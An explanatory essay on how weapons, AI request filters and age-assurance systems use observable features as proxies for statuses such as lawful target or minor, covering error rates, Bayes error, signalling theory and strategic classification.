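# Observable stand-ins for moral and legal status, and how people exploit them

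## Statuses, features and classifiers

Machines now make or inform many decisions that depend on moral or legal status. Some weapons, once a soldier has activated them, detect and strike on their own, so whether they attack a person within range depends on whether they classify that person as a lawful target. An AI model has to answer or refuse a request depending on whether the request is harmful. In Australia, social media platforms have to work out which of their users are under 16. No sensor can detect any of these statuses, so the systems have to use what they can record instead, such as heat and shape from a camera, the words of a request, or an image of a face.

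According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), an autonomous weapon strikes when its surroundings match a generalised "target profile", so its user cannot know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. Other military systems recommend whom to strike but leave the strike to a person. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) asked states to stop using such recommendations until international rules exist. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, puts the number of age checks on 32 services at over 69 million between July and December 2025, 23 times the figure for the previous six months (*Report on the use of age assurance*).

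### Status and proxy

A status is a moral or legal standing that changes how others may or must treat someone or something. Combatant, minor and harmful request are examples. In war, a soldier may shoot at enemy combatants but not at civilians. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts.

A feature is any property that a system can observe or measure, such as a temperature, a weight, a word or the texture of skin. No permission or duty follows from a feature alone. A person's being warm and upright doesn't give anyone else the right to shoot them. Status can change while features stay the same. When a user turns 16, the platform's duty to keep them out lapses, though their face looks the same as it did a minute earlier. A soldier who surrenders becomes *hors de combat*, out of the fight, and the law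 of war then protects him from attack, though his body heat and uniform haven't changed. Features can also change without affecting status, as when a boy of 14 grows a moustache.

A person or thing may have a status without any feature that marks it. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons, points out that the law presumes people and things to be civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. A weapon that held its fire only when it recognised a civilian would reverse that presumption by requiring civilians to identify themselves.

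A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, that a system uses in place of a status. Article 36 describes how weapon designers start from a human idea of a target, choose characteristics that a sensor can identify, and use those as a proxy for the target. The finished weapon "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data". For weapons aimed at people, Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) lists contours and gestures among the possible "proxy indicators". *Target profiles and labels*, a podcast transcript by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), separates two steps. Designers first turn a human concept into a pattern of data, and the machine later compares data from the world with that pattern. The pattern may represent the concept poorly, or the match between the data and the pattern may be poor.

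A proxy has practical effect only because somebody adopted a rule to treat whatever shows certain features as though it had a certain status. How far anyone should trust the rule depends on how the features are linked to the status. Some features come close to the fact that makes the status hold, some mark the status by agreement, and others merely tend to go with it.

### From features to a decision

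A classifier is a procedure for sorting things into classes. It combines features into a score and compares the score with a threshold to produce a decision. A landmine is a very simple classifier. Its feature is pressure on a plate, its score is how far a spring compresses, and it explodes when the weight on the plate exceeds a threshold. In Article 36's examples, the threshold is 10 kilograms for an anti-personnel mine and 150 kilograms for an anti-vehicle mine. The anti-personnel mine is designed for enemy soldiers, but a farmer or a cow also sets it off.

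Machine learning replaces the spring with a model that has learned from many examples how to turn an image or text into a score. In facial age estimation, the features are the pixels of a photograph and the score is an estimated age. The threshold is a "challenge age", which operators usually set above the legal limit to allow for error. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which covers age-estimation tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives 25 as a common choice where the limit is 18. Anyone who scores lower has to prove their age in some other way. A filter on requests to an AI model can work similarly, estimating the probability of harm from the wording and blocking requests that score above a set level. A score can also lead to partial restrictions. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, ChatGPT automatically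 restricts certain kinds of content when an account is estimated to belong to someone who may be under 18, but the account stays open.

Anyone can work out what weighs more than 10 kilograms and would therefore trigger the spring. With a learned model, as Article 36 notes, people may be unable to tell which characteristics trigger recognition, and an object that triggers it wrongly may not resemble the target in any way a person could see.

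### Missed cases and false alarms

A missed case is something that has the status but is classified as lacking it, and a false alarm is something that lacks the status but is classified as having it. The same error can be a missed case for one status and a false alarm for another, so it helps to specify the status for each decision.

| Decision | Status in question | Missed case | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
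| A weapon strikes or holds fire | Lawful target | A combatant whom the weapon passes over | A civilian, or a soldier who has surrendered, whom the weapon strikes |
| An AI model refuses or answers | Harmful request | A harmful request that the model answers | A harmless request that the model refuses |
| A platform excludes or admits | Under 16 | A 15-year-old whom the platform admits | A user of 16 or over whom the platform excludes |

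Published error rates follow no common convention, so readers have to check how each source defines its terms. For Hanaoka and colleagues, a "false positive" is a missed case, a person below the legal age whose estimated age reaches the challenge age. NIST (2026) keeps that usage in its current report cards on individual algorithms. Yoti (2023), a company that sells age estimation, uses the opposite convention. It reported a "true positive rate" of 99.93% for users aged 13 to 17, meaning that its system correctly estimated that share of them to be under 25. The other 0.07% would be false negatives in Yoti's terms and false positives in NIST's. In Article 36's paper, a false positive is a false alarm, a civilian whose appearance or behaviour matches the profile of a combatant. The internet security specialist Eric Rescorla avoids the ambiguity in *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a post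 on his blog Educated Guesswork, by using the terms "false accepts" and "false rejects".

Neither rate means much without the other. Rescorla's example is a broken pregnancy test that always reads "pregnant", which is useless even though it detects every pregnancy. For a given way of measuring, moving a working classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Raising the challenge age, for example, lets fewer minors through but makes more young adults produce documents.

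Rescorla also argues for counting errors over the whole decision. A check against a driving licence reads the date of birth almost perfectly, but around 9% of American adults have no valid licence, and a site that accepts no other proof turns them away. Engineers would call that a failure to enrol, but for a 40-year-old who is refused access it is a false alarm, even though nobody measured anything incorrectly.

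### A worked example

In an invented population of 1,000 people, 100 have some status. A classifier catches 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not. It therefore flags 90 people correctly, misses 10, and wrongly flags 45 of the remaining 900. Of the 135 people flagged, 45, or one in three, lack the status. The share of flagged people who lack the status is much higher than 5% because the 5% is a share of everyone without the status, and they outnumber those with it nine to one.

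The general rule is Bayes's theorem. Let *p* be the share of the population that has the status (the base rate), *c* the share of those people whom the classifier catches, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags. The proportion of flagged people who really have the status is then

*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

which in the example is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. The result depends heavily on *p*. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had the status, the same classifier would flag 9 of them along with about 50 others. Article 36 makes the corresponding point about a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. Its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area, and a commander who does not know that civilian engines match the profile cannot judge whether an attack would be lawful.

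Now suppose that half of the 90 people whom the classifier caught learn what it detects and hide it. The classifier now flags 45 people correctly and, as before, 45 wrongly. Half of those it flags lack the status, and it misses 55 people instead of 10. The classifier itself hasn't changed, and if its makers repeated their original test on people with no reason to hide, they would measure 90% and 5% again.

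The operator might not notice either. It sees that the number of flags has fallen from 135 to 90, and could naturally conclude that fewer people with the status are turning up. This makes counts of flags weak evidence. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report by Australia's online safety regulator, states that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, but warns that the figure is for accounts rather than children and does not indicate whether a platform has complied.

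People who have a status have a reason to hide its features when it brings a disadvantage, and people who lack it have a reason to copy them when it brings a benefit. If 45 of the 855 people whom the classifier correctly left unflagged had copied the features, it would have flagged 90 people correctly and 90 wrongly, so half of those flagged would again lack the status.

### Ordinary error and exploitation

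The 10 missed cases and 45 false alarms at the start of the example are ordinary error. They occur because people with and without the status overlap in their features, and because measurement is noisy. They would occur in the same numbers if nobody knew the classifier existed. The 45 people who later escape the classifier are exploiting it. They changed because of it, and would have a reason to change again if its makers switched to a different feature. Testers can estimate ordinary error from a representative sample, but they can learn very little about exploitation from a sample of people who are not trying to get past the check.

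People can exploit a check's ordinary errors. eSafety found that some platforms let children under 16 repeat the same age check until it gave a result of 16 or over. Educated Guesswork distinguishes deterministic errors, which tend to recur when the same person retakes the test, from random ones, which do not. Repeating a check helps only if some of its error is random. Facial age estimation has both kinds of error. Some people consistently look older than they are, but estimates for the same face also vary, as they did for a 58-year-old man across the frames of a one-minute video. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a check passes a certain undisguised 15-year-old at random one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, after five tries and 65% after ten.

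Some children are missed, though, because no classifier has examined them, not because they fooled one. When eSafety surveyed 898 parents in early 2026, two thirds of those whose child still had an account said that a platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) distinguishes "baseline accuracy", which is how accurate a system is when no user tries to get round it, from "circumvention resistance", which is how well it withstands such attempts. A buyer or regulator would want to know both, but most published figures measure baseline accuracy. For example, Hanaoka and colleagues note that NIST's evaluation does not test whether a system can detect active attacks.

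It may not be possible to express the second quantity as a single number. Educated Guesswork discusses a proposed New York rule that would require an age check to detect at least 98% of circumvention attempts. The percentage a system detects depends on who is trying to get around it. If most attempts are crude, a system can meet the standard even though a good method gets through every time. A system that meets the standard may also fail it later, once somebody finds a better method and others switch to it.

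## Whether observable features can settle a status

People can get round a check because the features it relies on can come apart from the status. Engineers might hope to find better features and close the gap. A short argument suggests that they can never close it completely:

1. Whether someone or something has a status depends on intentions, relations, history or rules.
2. A sensor records only how things appear at the time.
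3. Things that appear the same can differ in status.
4. Therefore no rule that takes only sensed features as its input can match the status in every case.

The last step follows because a classifier always gives the same output for the same input. If two people have the same features but different statuses, the classifier puts both in the same class and is wrong about one of them. More training or a different threshold would only change which one it gets wrong.

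The sixteenth birthday is the simplest case, since a person's status changes at midnight but their face looks the same in photographs taken just before and just after. A slight difference in age can also give identical twins a different status for a whole day. If one is born ten minutes before midnight and the other ten minutes after, then sixteen years later the first is old enough for a social media account in Australia a day before the second. Their faces may differ a little that day, but the twenty minutes between their births isn't the reason.

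An error of a minute or a day hardly matters in practice. The same reasoning applies, however, to a 14-year-old and a 19-year-old who look alike, and it sets a limit on accuracy. For each appearance *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the share of people with that appearance who have the status. The most accurate possible rule goes with the majority for each appearance and gets the minority wrong, so the lowest achievable error rate is the population average of

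min(*q*(*x*), 1 − *q*(*x*)).

The Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve when it judges status from a given set of observable features. If, hypothetically, 70% of users with a certain kind of face are under 16, a platform that excludes them all is wrong about 30% of them, and one that admits them all is wrong about 70%. The limit is zero only if nobody with the status has the same appearance as somebody without it.

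### Why a status depends on more than appearance

In *On Brute Facts*, the philosopher Anscombe (1958) asked what owing a grocer money for potatoes consists in. The customer ordered them, and the grocer delivered them and sent a bill. In a society that has buying and selling, the debt is nothing more than those facts. Yet the same events could take place as part of an amateur film, and a security camera in the shop would record the same thing. The order and the bill would then be acting, and the customer would owe nothing, even if the grocer let him keep the potatoes and he ate them.

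Anscombe called the delivery "brute" relative to the debt because, in the proper context, it is one of the facts that make the debt hold. The delivery in turn rests on more basic facts, such as that someone carted potatoes to the house and left them there. But if the grocer had arranged for a stranger to take them away again soon afterwards, he wouldn't have supplied the customer with anything. Anscombe thought nobody could list in advance all the circumstances that might make such a difference, since for every special context one can imagine a further one that changes its significance.

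She thought people can still know who owes what, because in normal circumstances the order and the delivery are enough to justify the claim, and exceptional circumstances "do not come into consideration without reason". This is also a fair account of why proxies usually work. But proxies rely on circumstances being normal, and someone who wants to deceive will try to change the circumstances while keeping the appearances normal.

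*The Construction of Social Reality* (Searle, 1995) builds a general theory around cases like this. Brute facts, such as the distance from the earth to the sun, hold without any human institution. Institutional facts, such as the fact that a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill, exist only under rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a bill issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). A flawless copy from another press would not be money, even if no examination of the paper could tell the two apart, because the rule depends on where the bill came from. Searle also describes ordering a beer in a Paris café. A film of the scene would show the waiter, the glass and the money left on the table, but not that the waiter never owned the beer or that the French government had licensed the owner to run the café.

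In a 1949 paper, which Kotsoglou (2017) discusses at length in *The Syntax of Legal Exceptions*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that the conditions for some legal concepts are necessary but not always sufficient. A law student who has learned the conditions for a valid contract, such as offer and acceptance, still has to learn what can defeat it, such as one party having signed under threat. Hart called such concepts "defeasible", and a full statement of their conditions needs the word "unless". He later retracted the paper's central claim, that saying a person did something ascribes responsibility to them rather than describing what happened. The point about exceptions doesn't depend on that claim, and according to Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, critics have consistently found it the most agreeable part of the paper.

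These accounts don't apply equally to every status. Being under 16 is not defeasible in Hart's sense, because a date of birth and a calendar settle it. The only reason a camera can't establish it is that the birth is in the past. Whether a request is harmful can depend on what the person asking intends, and whether a soldier may attack someone depends heavily on context. For some legal statuses the argument fails altogether. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, mentions a rule under which police may cite all drivers who exceed 55 miles per hour, and only those. Apart from measurement error, a radar gun can settle whether a driver has done that, because the rule's condition is something a sensor can measure.

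The claim that sensors record only present appearances also needs qualifying somewhat, since a system can store what it records. An account opened in 2008 is older than any of today's 15-year-olds, so it probably doesn't belong to one, unless a parent has handed it over. A long record of appearances can therefore be much better evidence than a single photograph, but it still allows for exceptions like this one.

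*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) gives a wartime example of things that look the same but differ in status. A soldier sees the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The soldier may be right, but only by luck, because the charity helps combatants too.

### Three links between a feature and a status

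How a proxy fails depends on what connects it to the status. The closest connection is to a constituting fact, the fact that makes the status hold, such as a date of birth for being a minor. Nobody can change their date of birth, but a system has only records of it, such as a passport or a register entry, and people can forge those. A clerk may also have written down the wrong date, or a child may present an older sibling's genuine, accurate passport.

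Many statuses have no such record. For example, no register lists what people intend to do with the answers to their questions. In other cases, a status may consist entirely of its record. Searle points out in *Human Social Reality and Language* that most money has no physical existence apart from a bank's record of it. A bank's computer that reads a customer's balance therefore isn't using a proxy that could differ from the money.

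A conventional sign, such as a red cross or a white flag, indicates a status because people have agreed that it does. Searle's remarks on chess help to show how such a sign differs from a fact that constitutes a status. It is a rule of chess that checkmate wins the game, but only a convention that the king is larger than a pawn. Players who had lost the king could use a bottle cap instead, because a piece's role in the rules makes it the king. Similarly, painting a red cross on a lorry full of ammunition doesn't make it an ambulance. People design signs to be easy to recognise and reproduce, which makes them easy to abuse. Signs also fail when people entitled to them can't display them, as when a soldier who wants to surrender has nothing white to wave.

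Most of the features that machines use, such as smooth skin for youth or a long thin object for a rifle, are merely correlated with a status, not agreed signs of it. Even a very strong correlation can be a poor guide to an individual case. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* cites a Humane Society finding that pit bulls accounted for 20 of the 28 recorded deaths from dog bites in the United States between 1983 and 1987, though only 1% of American dogs were pit bulls. On those figures, a pit bull was roughly 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone. But the country had far more than 20 pit bulls, so a rule that classed every pit bull as a killer would have been wrong about almost all of them.

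A feature that only correlates with a status will misclassify some cases even when nobody interferes. People can also often mimic a status they lack by acquiring the feature, and they can conceal a status they have by getting rid of it. According to Goodhart's law, the correlation tends to weaken once the way people are treated depends on it.

A soldier may wear both an army badge, which is a conventional sign of membership, and camouflage trousers, which are only correlated with membership because civilians wear them too. A model trained on labelled photographs uses both as patterns of pixels that accompanied a label. The badge has no special authority in the model's classifications unless the designers add a separate rule for it.

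### Would enough data be sufficient?

A critic could accept all this and still object that the facts determine a status. Two situations alike in every respect, including their history, the intentions of everyone involved and the laws in force, could not differ in status. Philosophers say the status "supervenes" on the facts. On this view, a system with enough data should be able to classify every case correctly.

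Searle could accept the starting point, since he holds that waiters, restaurants and money are all physical phenomena in a single physical world. The difficulty is how much "enough" would have to include. The system would need to know what the grocer and the customer had agreed beforehand to tell a sale from a film scene, and where each note was printed to tell a banknote from a perfect copy, and a sharper camera would not reveal either fact. Searle adds that no physical or chemical description is adequate to define "money" or "waiter", so even with a complete physical record, someone would still have to work out which arrangements of matter count. If Anscombe is right about special contexts, no finite list of features rules out every exception, though a good list might cover nearly all the exceptions that ever occur.

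The objection is still partly right. The argument holds only for a given set of features, and adding a feature can lower the minimum error rate but never raise it. A platform that has a reliable date of birth as well as a photograph can tell whether a user has passed the relevant birthday. But it learns this from a record that somebody else made, not from the face, so the remaining errors are errors in the records.

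### People rely on proxies too

People can't perceive a status directly either. Shopkeepers judge age by looking at customers, and Devitt lists several ways an enemy fighter can mislead a soldier, including leaving off a uniform, hiding weapons and travelling with a child. The argument applies to the soldier's eyes as much as to a camera, so it is no reason to expect people to make fewer mistakes than machines. Showing that they do would require comparing the two on the same task.

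People can consider features beyond the ones they started with. A passer-by who notices a film crew outside the grocer's will see the delivery differently, though nobody told him to check for film crews. Courts have a procedure for raising exceptions, whereas a landmine gives the person who steps on it no chance to raise one. In a 2015 book that Kotsoglou reviews, the legal theorist Luís Duarte d'Almeida argues that a court can decide a case without establishing the absence of every possible exception. It can leave exceptions aside unless somebody raises one.

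How much room there is for exceptions depends more on the procedure than on whether a person or a machine follows it. A soldier ordered to shoot at anything that moves has no more room for exceptions than a landmine has. An AI model, by contrast, can ask users why they want a piece of information. The answer may help, but it is another feature that users can fake.

Governments disagree about how far this limits the use of autonomous weapons. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports that a number of states and the ICRC think some rules of war require judgements of context that technical indicators cannot capture. The United States and the United Kingdom do not think those rules prevent heavy reliance on autonomous functions, provided that decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. Bruun and colleagues also found that states disagree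 about whether the limit is technical or legal. Better classifiers could remove a technical limit, but a legal requirement for human judgement would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

### Rules that are crude on purpose

Legislators often choose crude rules deliberately, so it isn't obvious why a crude classifier is a problem. Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of 16. The rule is meant to limit driving to responsible people, but some 15-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults don't. Relative to its purpose, the rule is over-inclusive, since it bars some people who should be allowed to drive, and under-inclusive, since it allows some who shouldn't. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign has the same two faults, because read literally it excludes a well-behaved guide dog and allows a bear.

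A waiter who treated the sign as a rule of thumb would admit the guide dog and turn away the bear. For Schauer, people follow a rule only to the extent that they stick to its terms even where those terms fail to serve its purpose. He regards this as a matter of degree. Between the extremes, an official might decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule as one consideration. Schauer's defence of rules rests largely on how they allocate power. A police officer told to cite anyone driving above 55 miles per hour has much less discretion than one told to "ensure safe driving".

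Age limits are themselves proxies for maturity, which doesn't change abruptly on a birthday. But by enacting the limit, the legislature made age itself the legal condition, rather than just evidence of maturity. A platform that excludes a very mature 15-year-old under a limit of 16 has therefore applied the law correctly. No legislature has enacted a rule that anyone whose face looks 16 counts as 16. An age estimate based on someone's face is a guess about whether the legal condition holds, so a platform that admits a 15-year-old because she looks older has made a mistake by the law's standard.

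A legislature could give apparent age a legal role, for instance by requiring shops to ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25. Looking under 25 would then have a legal consequence of its own, though it wouldn't make anyone a minor. Schauer's defence of crude rules would cover the duty to ask, but not a shop that skipped the proof and decided the customer's age by appearance alone.

Date of birth also has an advantage over appearance as a crude condition, because the person can't change it. A 15-year-old may be able to get past a camera by dressing differently, but she would still be under the age limit.

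### Exactness and usefulness

The claim that machines cannot recognise a status must be narrowed to meet these objections. If two cases can share every feature that a system uses and still differ in status, the system cannot be right about both. Many proxies therefore cannot be exact, but this doesn't show that their errors are common or that they aren't worth using. A facial age check that seldom errs may be a sensible way to decide who has to show a document, and even a fairly inaccurate check may be sensible if showing the document is easy.

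How often two cases look the same but differ in status depends on what people can gain from the difference. Hardly any grocery deliveries are scenes from a film, because staging one doesn't get anyone out of paying. If customers could cancel their bills by filming their deliveries, many more would do it. The shop's records would look the same, but an order and a delivery would be much weaker evidence of a debt.

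High accuracy in a test doesn't show that a proxy would stay accurate under such a change. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank about to fire at a building. An enemy has taken over her data feed to show civilians walking past, and by coincidence there really are civilians there. Her belief is true, and she has good reason for it because the feed has been reliable before. But she would believe the same if the street were empty. Devitt uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's term and says her belief doesn't "track" the facts. A tester who compared the feed with the street at that moment would score the feed as correct.

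### Poor measurement and discrimination by proxy

Social scientists have long studied the related problem of measuring attributes that nobody can observe directly, which they call constructs. A measure has construct validity to the extent that evidence and theory support reading its scores as measurements of the construct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), drawing on the psychologist Samuel Messick, describes two main threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the construct, or its scores may depend on something other than the construct.

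*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to computer systems. One of its examples is COMPAS, a tool American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. The tool's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but police sometimes arrest innocent people and fail to catch guilty ones. Another is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, which measured monthly income by adding up the wages received over a rolling month. The system could count £1,000 paid on 30 March and another £1,000 paid on 29 April as a monthly wage of £2,000, and the claimant could lose benefit as a result.

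Better measurement would fix the Universal Credit error, because the software could match each payment to the month it was for, but it would not fix the birthday problem. Jacobs and Wallach explain that averaging many measurements of a person's height, taken with an unbiased ruler, gives a result close to the true height. But averaging a system's age estimates from many photographs of a 15-year-old who looks 19 would give a result close to 19, which is a good measure of her apparent age but not of her actual age.

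Deliberate misreporting can also produce measurement errors that don't average out. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by a larger amount.

Measurement can also go wrong because people disagree about what they want to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate debates about whether a definition captures the right concept from debates about whether an instrument measures what the definition describes. In their example, a researcher might define text that demeans social groups by patterns such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and a colleague might object that the list leaves out common slurs. They could settle that dispute before anyone built a classifier. "Harmful request" invites similar disputes. "Under 16" is clear, but even a perfect measurement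 of a person's face would not show whether they are under 16, so the gap between appearance and status can remain when nobody disputes the concept.

Discrimination by proxy is a different problem, in which a decision-maker uses a permitted feature to sort people by a status that the law forbids them to consider. *Use of Explicit and Implicit Age Indicators*, a policy page from AARP, the American organisation for older people, gives the example of employers who use years of experience as a proxy for age. *The Age of Racism* (2023) argues that officials can, in turn, deliberately use age as a proxy for race, because American law permits distinctions by age more readily than distinctions by race.

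In such cases a more accurate proxy does more harm, because it sorts people more reliably by the forbidden status. In age checks, however, a more accurate proxy helps the platform meet its legal duty to act on whether a user is under 16. Judging people by a proxy may still wrong them, but that is a separate moral question. A single system can also both misjudge people and sort them by a forbidden status. For example, an employer could screen job applicants with software that misjudges their experience, and use experience to keep out older people.

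## How people adapt to a classifier

Economists and biologists studied the incentive to change one's appearance long before machine learning, in work known as signalling theory. Employers, mates or predators played the role of the classifier.

### Signs and mimics

A taxi driver has a few seconds to decide whether to let a stranger into the car. *Streetwise* (Gambetta and Hamill, 2005) cites an estimate that American taxi drivers are sixty times more likely than the average worker to be murdered on the job. The driver wants to know whether the stranger is dangerous, but can see only things like clothes and manner.

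The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta described this problem in general terms. People have hidden properties (*krypta*), such as honesty, which observers have to infer from visible signs (*manifesta*). A dishonest person gains by showing the signs of an honest one, so observers have to ask whether the signs deserve trust before relying on them. Someone who shows the signs without having the property is a mimic. Being under 16 is a hidden property, and a proxy for it consists of visible signs.

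Let *b* be what a person gains by showing a sign, *c*₁ the cost of showing it for somebody who has the property, and *c*₀ the cost for somebody who lacks it. The sign is trustworthy if

*c*₁ < *b* < *c*₀,

because it is then worth showing for those who have the property and too costly for those who do not.

*Signalling theory*, an introduction to the field, traces signalling models to the economist Michael Spence in 1973 and the biologist Amotz Zahavi in 1975. Spence's example was education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find studying easier, a degree can indicate ability even when the course taught nothing useful. Suppose a degree is worth 100 in extra pay, and costs an able person 60 in fees and effort and a less able person 120. Only the able will study. If a shorter course halved both costs, everybody would study, and employers would learn nothing about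 ability from a degree. Studying would still cost able people less, but a degree indicates ability only if the extra pay falls between the two groups' costs.

A check can be hard to fake without burdening honest people. A 40-year-old can easily show a passport, for example, while a child would find it hard to forge one. Zahavi, by contrast, proposed that animals' signals are honest because they are costly, so a male's elaborate ornaments demonstrate his quality to potential mates by handicapping him. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call this idea erroneous, and Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a mathematical argument against it. In the 2023 paper's models, the cost to honest signallers has no effect on whether honesty is stable, and it can be zero or even negative. Signals stay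 honest because of the trade-off that a signaller would face by exaggerating. The inequality above likewise allows *c*₁ to be zero as long as *c*₀ exceeds *b*.

The amount of mimicry also depends on how hard observers look for it, which in turn depends on how much mimicry they expect. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models this as a game and finds that, in equilibrium, the rate of mimicry depends on how much observers care about catching mimics, not on how much mimics want to get through. Suppose, for example, that examining a person takes one unit of effort and always exposes a mimic, and that exposing one is worth 20 units. Examining people is then worthwhile only if more than one in twenty is a mimic. Below that rate, observers stop looking, so mimicry becomes safe and increases, while above it they look harder and mimicry falls. The rate settles around one in twenty even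 if the mimics' lives are at stake.

### Mimicry, concealment and planting

People can conceal a status they have as well as mimic one they lack. A shoplifter who carries an old receipt to look like a paying customer is using mimicry, and one who takes the security tag off a coat is using concealment. The choice between them depends on what the system does by default. A shop's door alarm lets everyone through unless it detects a tag, so concealment is enough. A ticket barrier stops everyone who can't produce a ticket, so a person without one needs mimicry.

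The same act can be both concealment and mimicry. A 15-year-old who passes for 16 conceals that she is under the age limit and mimics someone who is not.

Planting means putting the features of a status on somebody else. For example, a thief could slip a tagged item into another customer's bag. This produces a false alarm against a person who did nothing to cause it and may not know that anything has changed. Mathematical models of adaptation mostly leave planting out, because each person in them changes only their own features.

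### The model of strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game between the designer of a rule and the people it classifies. The paper starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could choose pupils by the number of books their parents own, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

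The game has a fixed order. The designer first publishes a rule *h*, which gives 1 to anyone who passes and 0 to anyone who fails. Each person starts with features *x* and can change them to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′). The person then chooses the *x*′ that maximises

*h*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′).

This notation comes from *Strategic ML* (Rosenfeld 2024), a tutorial on the field. Hardt and colleagues score a failure as −1, so passing is worth 2 in their paper, but the unit makes no difference. People who already pass stay where they are. Everyone else looks for the change that would let them pass with the least effort, and makes it if passing is worth more than that effort.

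The designer can predict all this and chooses the rule that will be right most often once people have responded. A decision is right if it matches the person's true status before they changed anything. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds.

### A worked case

Suppose that people are qualified for something if their true score is 60 or more. Passing is worth 1 and each extra point costs 0.1, so it is worth adding up to ten points. To keep the numbers round, assume that somebody who would only break even makes the change. (Hardt and colleagues assume the opposite, which matters only for people exactly at the limit.)

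A cutoff at 60 admits everyone who starts at 50 or above, because passing is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 10 points. The designer can restore accuracy by moving the cutoff to 70, which admits only the qualified people, who start at 60 or above. But a person who starts at 60 now has to put in as much effort as passing is worth, and a person who starts at 65 has to put in half as much. Unqualified people make no effort because they have no chance of passing, so keeping them out takes effort only from qualified people. Researchers call this effort "social burden".

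Now suppose that unqualified people need only 0.05 units of effort to fake each point instead of 0.1, while the effort qualified people need per point stays the same. Unqualified people can then add 20 points.

| Cost per point if unqualified | Cutoff | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 50 to 59 | None |
| 0.1 | 70 | None | None |
| 0.05 | 70 | 50 to 59 | None |
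| 0.05 | 75 | 55 to 59 | 60 to 64 |
| 0.05 | 80 | None | 60 to 69 |

A cutoff at 70 once again admits fakers from 50 up. A cutoff at 80 keeps out all fakers but excludes genuine people between 60 and 70. If the same number of people have each score, every cutoff from 70 to 80 misclassifies the same number, and any cutoff outside that range misclassifies more. The designer can choose who is misclassified but can't reduce the number further. A cutoff can separate the two groups perfectly only if gaining a point is at least as hard for unqualified people as for qualified people. When it is easier for unqualified people, the narrowest possible range of misclassified scores is as wide as the difference between how far the two groups can raise their scores.

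A designer may be able to raise the cost of faking instead of moving the cutoff. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points to audit risk. Suppose the operator checks one in ten of those who pass and fines fakers 10. The fine adds an average of 1 to the cost of faking, so faking is no longer worthwhile for anyone, and the cutoff can return to 60, where qualified people have no cost. This works only if the operator can reliably find out who was qualified and can collect the fine.

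### More than one feature

Real classifiers use many features, which makes the designer's problem harder. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient solution for "separable" costs, where each set of features has its own cost and moving to a more costly set costs the difference. For example, someone with 50 books who wants 100 pays for 50 more. If two sets have the same cost, anyone who can reach one can reach the other, so a rule that accepts only one achieves nothing, because people will switch to it. The designer may as well put a cutoff on the cost itself, and can estimate the best cutoff from labelled examples. A feature that anyone can change for free is therefore useless to the designer, however well it predicted status before the rule was published.

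For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, if a similar conjecture holds, no efficient method can always find even a rule that is better than those close to it. Both results concern the worst case, and a particular problem may be much easier.

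Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can make a message look harmless by deleting the link to malware, but that defeats the message's purpose, so they modelled the change as a large loss to the spammer. Their method beat a standard classifier even when only a little gaming occurred and their assumptions about such losses were somewhat wrong. Rosenfeld calls the field's experiments "semi-synthetic". The data are typically real, but the researchers use their own model to simulate how people adapt, so the experiments are better evidence about the methods than about how people behave.

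### Gaming and improvement

Unlike in the cases so far, people who change their features sometimes change their true status too. A student who learns that a university looks at exam marks might study harder, which would raise both their mark and their knowledge.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by what a person's response to a classifier causes. The response is gaming if it changes the classification but not the true status, and improvement if it changes both. In the paper's example, a software company filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more will improve if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without raising their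 skill. The company's records could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

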